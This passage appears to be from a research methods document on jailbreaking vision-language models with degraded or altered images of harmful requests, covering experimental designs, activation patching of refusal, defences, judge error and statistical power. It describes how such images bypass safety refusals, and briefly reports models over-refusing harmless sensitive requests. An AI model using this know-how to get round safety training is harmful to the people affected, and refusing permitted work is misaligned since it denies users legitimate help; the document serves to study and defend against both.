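Random assignment also makes it possible to calculate how likely a result is to occur by chance. There are 70 ways to choose four kinds from eight, so if the draw had no effect, the four included kinds would rank as the top four for refusal about 1.4% of the time. Choosing three kinds from six allows only 20 draws, and the included kinds would rank as the top three by chance 5% of the time.

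### Crossing unfamiliarity with difficulty

A factorial design tests every combination of its factors, which here are whether safety training included the kind of image being tested and whether the image is easy or hard to read. The invented refusal rates below illustrate four possible results.

| Image | Only coverage matters | Only difficulty matters | Both matter separately | Only the combination matters |
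|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included, easy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Not included, easy | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Included, hard | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Not included, hard | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Comparing only the top and bottom rows would show a fall of 20 to 40 points in every case, so it could not identify the cause. The last column is a real possibility, because Song and colleagues found large effects only when degraded text came with a role-play wrapper. Weaknesses that have little effect separately can apparently have a large effect together.

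It is hard to measure how difficult an image's text is for a model to read. Transcription accuracy isn't enough, because Qwen3-VL-32B's attack success rate differed by 16 points between two resolutions at which it transcribed the text almost perfectly. Researchers could also measure the layer at which the text becomes usable, using the method in *Where Vision Becomes Text*. Doing this with harmless text would keep the measure of difficulty independent of refusal. Every image should also produce the same number of tokens.

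### Fine-tuning with matched controls

Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning pilot on irregular lettering had no model trained on the same refusals in typed form. A full version would give every model the same requests, the same number of examples and the same number of training steps, and change only the form:

- Harmful requests as typed text, with refusals.
- Harmful requests in clean images, with refusals.
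- Harmful requests in altered images, with refusals.
- Harmless text in altered images, with correct transcriptions.

The model trained on transcriptions is the most informative addition, because it practices reading altered images without learning any new refusals. If the jailbreaks happen because altered images are hard to read, this practice should restore some of the refusals the model already gives to clean images. If they happen because the model hasn't learned to refuse requests in altered images, the practice should help little, and it might even lead to more jailbreaks by making harmful requests easier to answer. The typed and clean-image controls test how far general practice in refusing carries over to altered images.

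All four models also need the same harmless examples, and the test set should include a kind of altered image that none of them has seen.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces hidden states from one run of a model with those from another. For an altered image, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean harmful image that it refuses, and save the hidden states.
2. Run it on a mildly altered version that it answers. Both images must be the same size so that their positions correspond.
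3. Run the altered version again, but at one layer replace the hidden state at a chosen position with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure whether refusal returns.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions, and then in reverse, with altered states placed in the clean run.

If P is the probability of refusal, the recovery is

R = (P_patched − P_altered) / (P_clean − P_altered)

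Suppose the model refuses the clean image with probability 80% and the altered one with probability 40%. If a patch raises the refusal probability for the altered image to 70%, then R = 30/40 = 0.75, meaning the patch restores three-quarters of what was lost.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their safe and unsafe pairs. In the earlier layers, replacing the states for the edited part of the image changed the verdict. In later layers this had less effect, and replacing the state at the final position changed the verdict instead. The average recovery at the final position first exceeded 0.5 at layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, layer 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, counting from zero. An average direction calculated from other pairs worked at about the same depth, so the late signal was partly shared across examples.

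These results are evidence against the idea that the safety check ends in the first few layers. In all three models, the final position began to determine the verdict more than halfway through the layers, so a model could read an input slightly late and still use it in the verdict. But the models were asked for a yes-or-no safety judgement, and whether they refuse an ordinary request might be determined earlier. For each model, the analysis also used only the image pairs it classified correctly, 15 to 25 of the 60, and none of the images were degraded.

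To test the timing account, researchers would locate two layers in the same model: the last layer at which clean image states can still restore refusal, and the layer at which the altered image's harmful meaning becomes usable. Delay can be the explanation only if the second layer comes after the first.

Patching the image positions is a weak test of the third crux because it restores clean text along with everything else, so the refusal's return would fit every account. Researchers could instead patch only the component along the refusal direction at the final position, and check that answers to harmless questions about the same image don't change. They should also vary the run that supplies the replacement states (the donor). A different harmful request would supply a refusal signal without the right content, and a harmless image of the same size would show how much disruption patching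 causes by itself. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that work on patching methods has stressed donor selection and controls of this kind.

Work on harmless tasks shows how much depends on the choice of position:

- *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pictures that conflict with expectation, such as a blue banana. Patching the text positions changed at most 2% of answers in nine models, while patching the image positions reproduced nearly the full effect.
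- *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that patching the text positions at all layers together gave the correct answer in at least 81% of cases with natural images. This held even for a task where its paired patching tests had found almost no effect at those positions.

A failed patch at one layer is weak evidence that a position doesn't matter. How the experiment damages the image matters too. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance. That works for tracing where visual information travels, but a weak-OOD experiment needs a milder change because it studies a model that can still read the request.

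### Transcription and the safety instruction

Song and colleagues' defence combined transcription with an instruction to check for harm and refuse. Testing four conditions on both clean and altered images would separate the effects of these two steps: neither step, transcription only, the safety instruction only, and both.

If difficulty is the cause, transcription alone should help with altered images but do little for clean ones, whereas it should help with both if safety training mainly covers typed text. In the one relevant result from Song and colleagues, the full defence lowered Doubao's ASR from 3.8% to 1.0% on the sharp images with adversarial typography. So few attacks succeeded without the defence that this result leaves little room to measure either effect.

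Transcribing also makes the model write more before it answers. The full defence lengthened replies by 102% on average. A fair control would have the model first write an irrelevant passage of the same length. Another condition could supply a correct transcript with the image, so that the model has the request as text without having to read it from the image.

Extra reasoning on its own doesn't always increase refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tested Qwen3.5-9B with and without written reasoning. Given openly harmful typed requests and no image, the model refused 98.5% of the time with reasoning and 99.6% without. When a neutral question came with a harmful picture, it refused 50.8% of the time with reasoning and 93.4% without. When the harm was in written text in the image, the rates were 93.9% and 100%. None of these images were degraded, and some of the extra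 answers the model gave with reasoning may have been harmless. Even so, developers can't assume from these results that more reasoning will fix the weakness.

### Rules for measuring the outcomes

Every condition should get the same number of tries, and researchers should fix the strength levels before they see any attack results. They can set the levels using harmless text or a separate set of requests that they then discard. All conditions should run in the same session, because the models' replies in *The Uncontrolled Variable* varied even on their most deterministic setting.

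Judges should score refusal, recognition and answer quality on the same replies. Published totals often come from separate runs, which is probably why some refusal rates and attack success rates are inconsistent with each other. Joint scores also let researchers calculate each factor in the two-factor formula directly. Judges won't be able to tell from some vague replies whether the model understood the request, so those replies need their own category and a follow-up question.

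People should check a sample of verdicts at every strength level. Song and colleagues' two human experts agreed almost perfectly on the replies that had divided their judge models (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a judge can be reliable overall and still make more errors in one condition. If *p* is the true success rate, the judge reports

p_reported = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

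Suppose the true jailbreak success rate is 45% for both clean and mildly altered images, and the judge correctly labels 95% of real successes. If it also mislabels 2% of failures as successes for clean images and 12% for altered ones, the measured rates would be 43.9% and 49.4%. The judge's errors alone would produce this 5.5-point rise.

Tests for over-refusal need harmless requests with altered images, and some of those requests should sound dangerous. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, a blank image changed the refusal rate for neutral requests by no more than 2 points on three of four commercial models. For harmless requests about sensitive subjects, it raised the rate by 23 to 51 points on three of the four. A test that used only neutral material, such as receipts and charts, would have missed most of that increase.

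### How many requests are enough

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists. For two separate groups of requests with success rates near *p*, the number needed in each group to detect a difference δ is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Squaring the sum of their unrounded values gives about 7.85. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, n is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 requests per group and 3,140 replies in all.

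By the same formula, a study with 50 requests per condition, like the fine-tuning pilot, has 80% power to detect a difference of about 28 percentage points when rates are near 50%. The detectable difference falls to 14 points with 200 requests per condition and about 7 with 770.

Pairing, or giving both conditions the same requests, saves replies because only the requests that switch between success and failure reveal anything about the difference. If D is the share that switch in either direction, the number of requests needed is roughly

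n = 7.85 × D / δ²

| Share of requests that switch | Requests needed | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 30% | 942 | 1,884 |
| 16% | 502 | 1,004 |
| 10% | 314 | 628 |

At a success rate of 50%, half the requests would switch if the two results for each request were unrelated, and pairing would not reduce the number of requests needed. Real results are usually related, because some requests are much easier to refuse than others. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, 8 of 100 typed requests switched from refusal to an answer when padded with the most filler text, and 8 switched the other way. At that rate, a paired study would need about 500 requests to detect a 5-point difference, less than a third of what an unpaired study would need.

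When the same researchers compared the padded text with the largest blank image, 33 requests switched towards refusal and 1 switched away. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired data, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if switches in both directions were equally likely. Here the two-sided probability is 2 × (1 + 34) / 2³⁴, or about 4 in a billion.

The factorial design needs more data to test whether unfamiliarity matters more when an image is hard to read. That test compares two differences, so the sampling errors of all four cells add up. Without pairing, detecting a 5-point gap between the differences takes about 3,140 requests per cell. Detecting the average effect of either factor takes about 785 per cell, because each average uses all four cells.

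Extra requests can't make up for too few trained models. If safety training gives somewhat different results each time, sending 10,000 requests to one model will measure that model very precisely but won't show whether another training run would give the same result. For experiments that involve training, several smaller runs with different random draws are a better use of the same budget.
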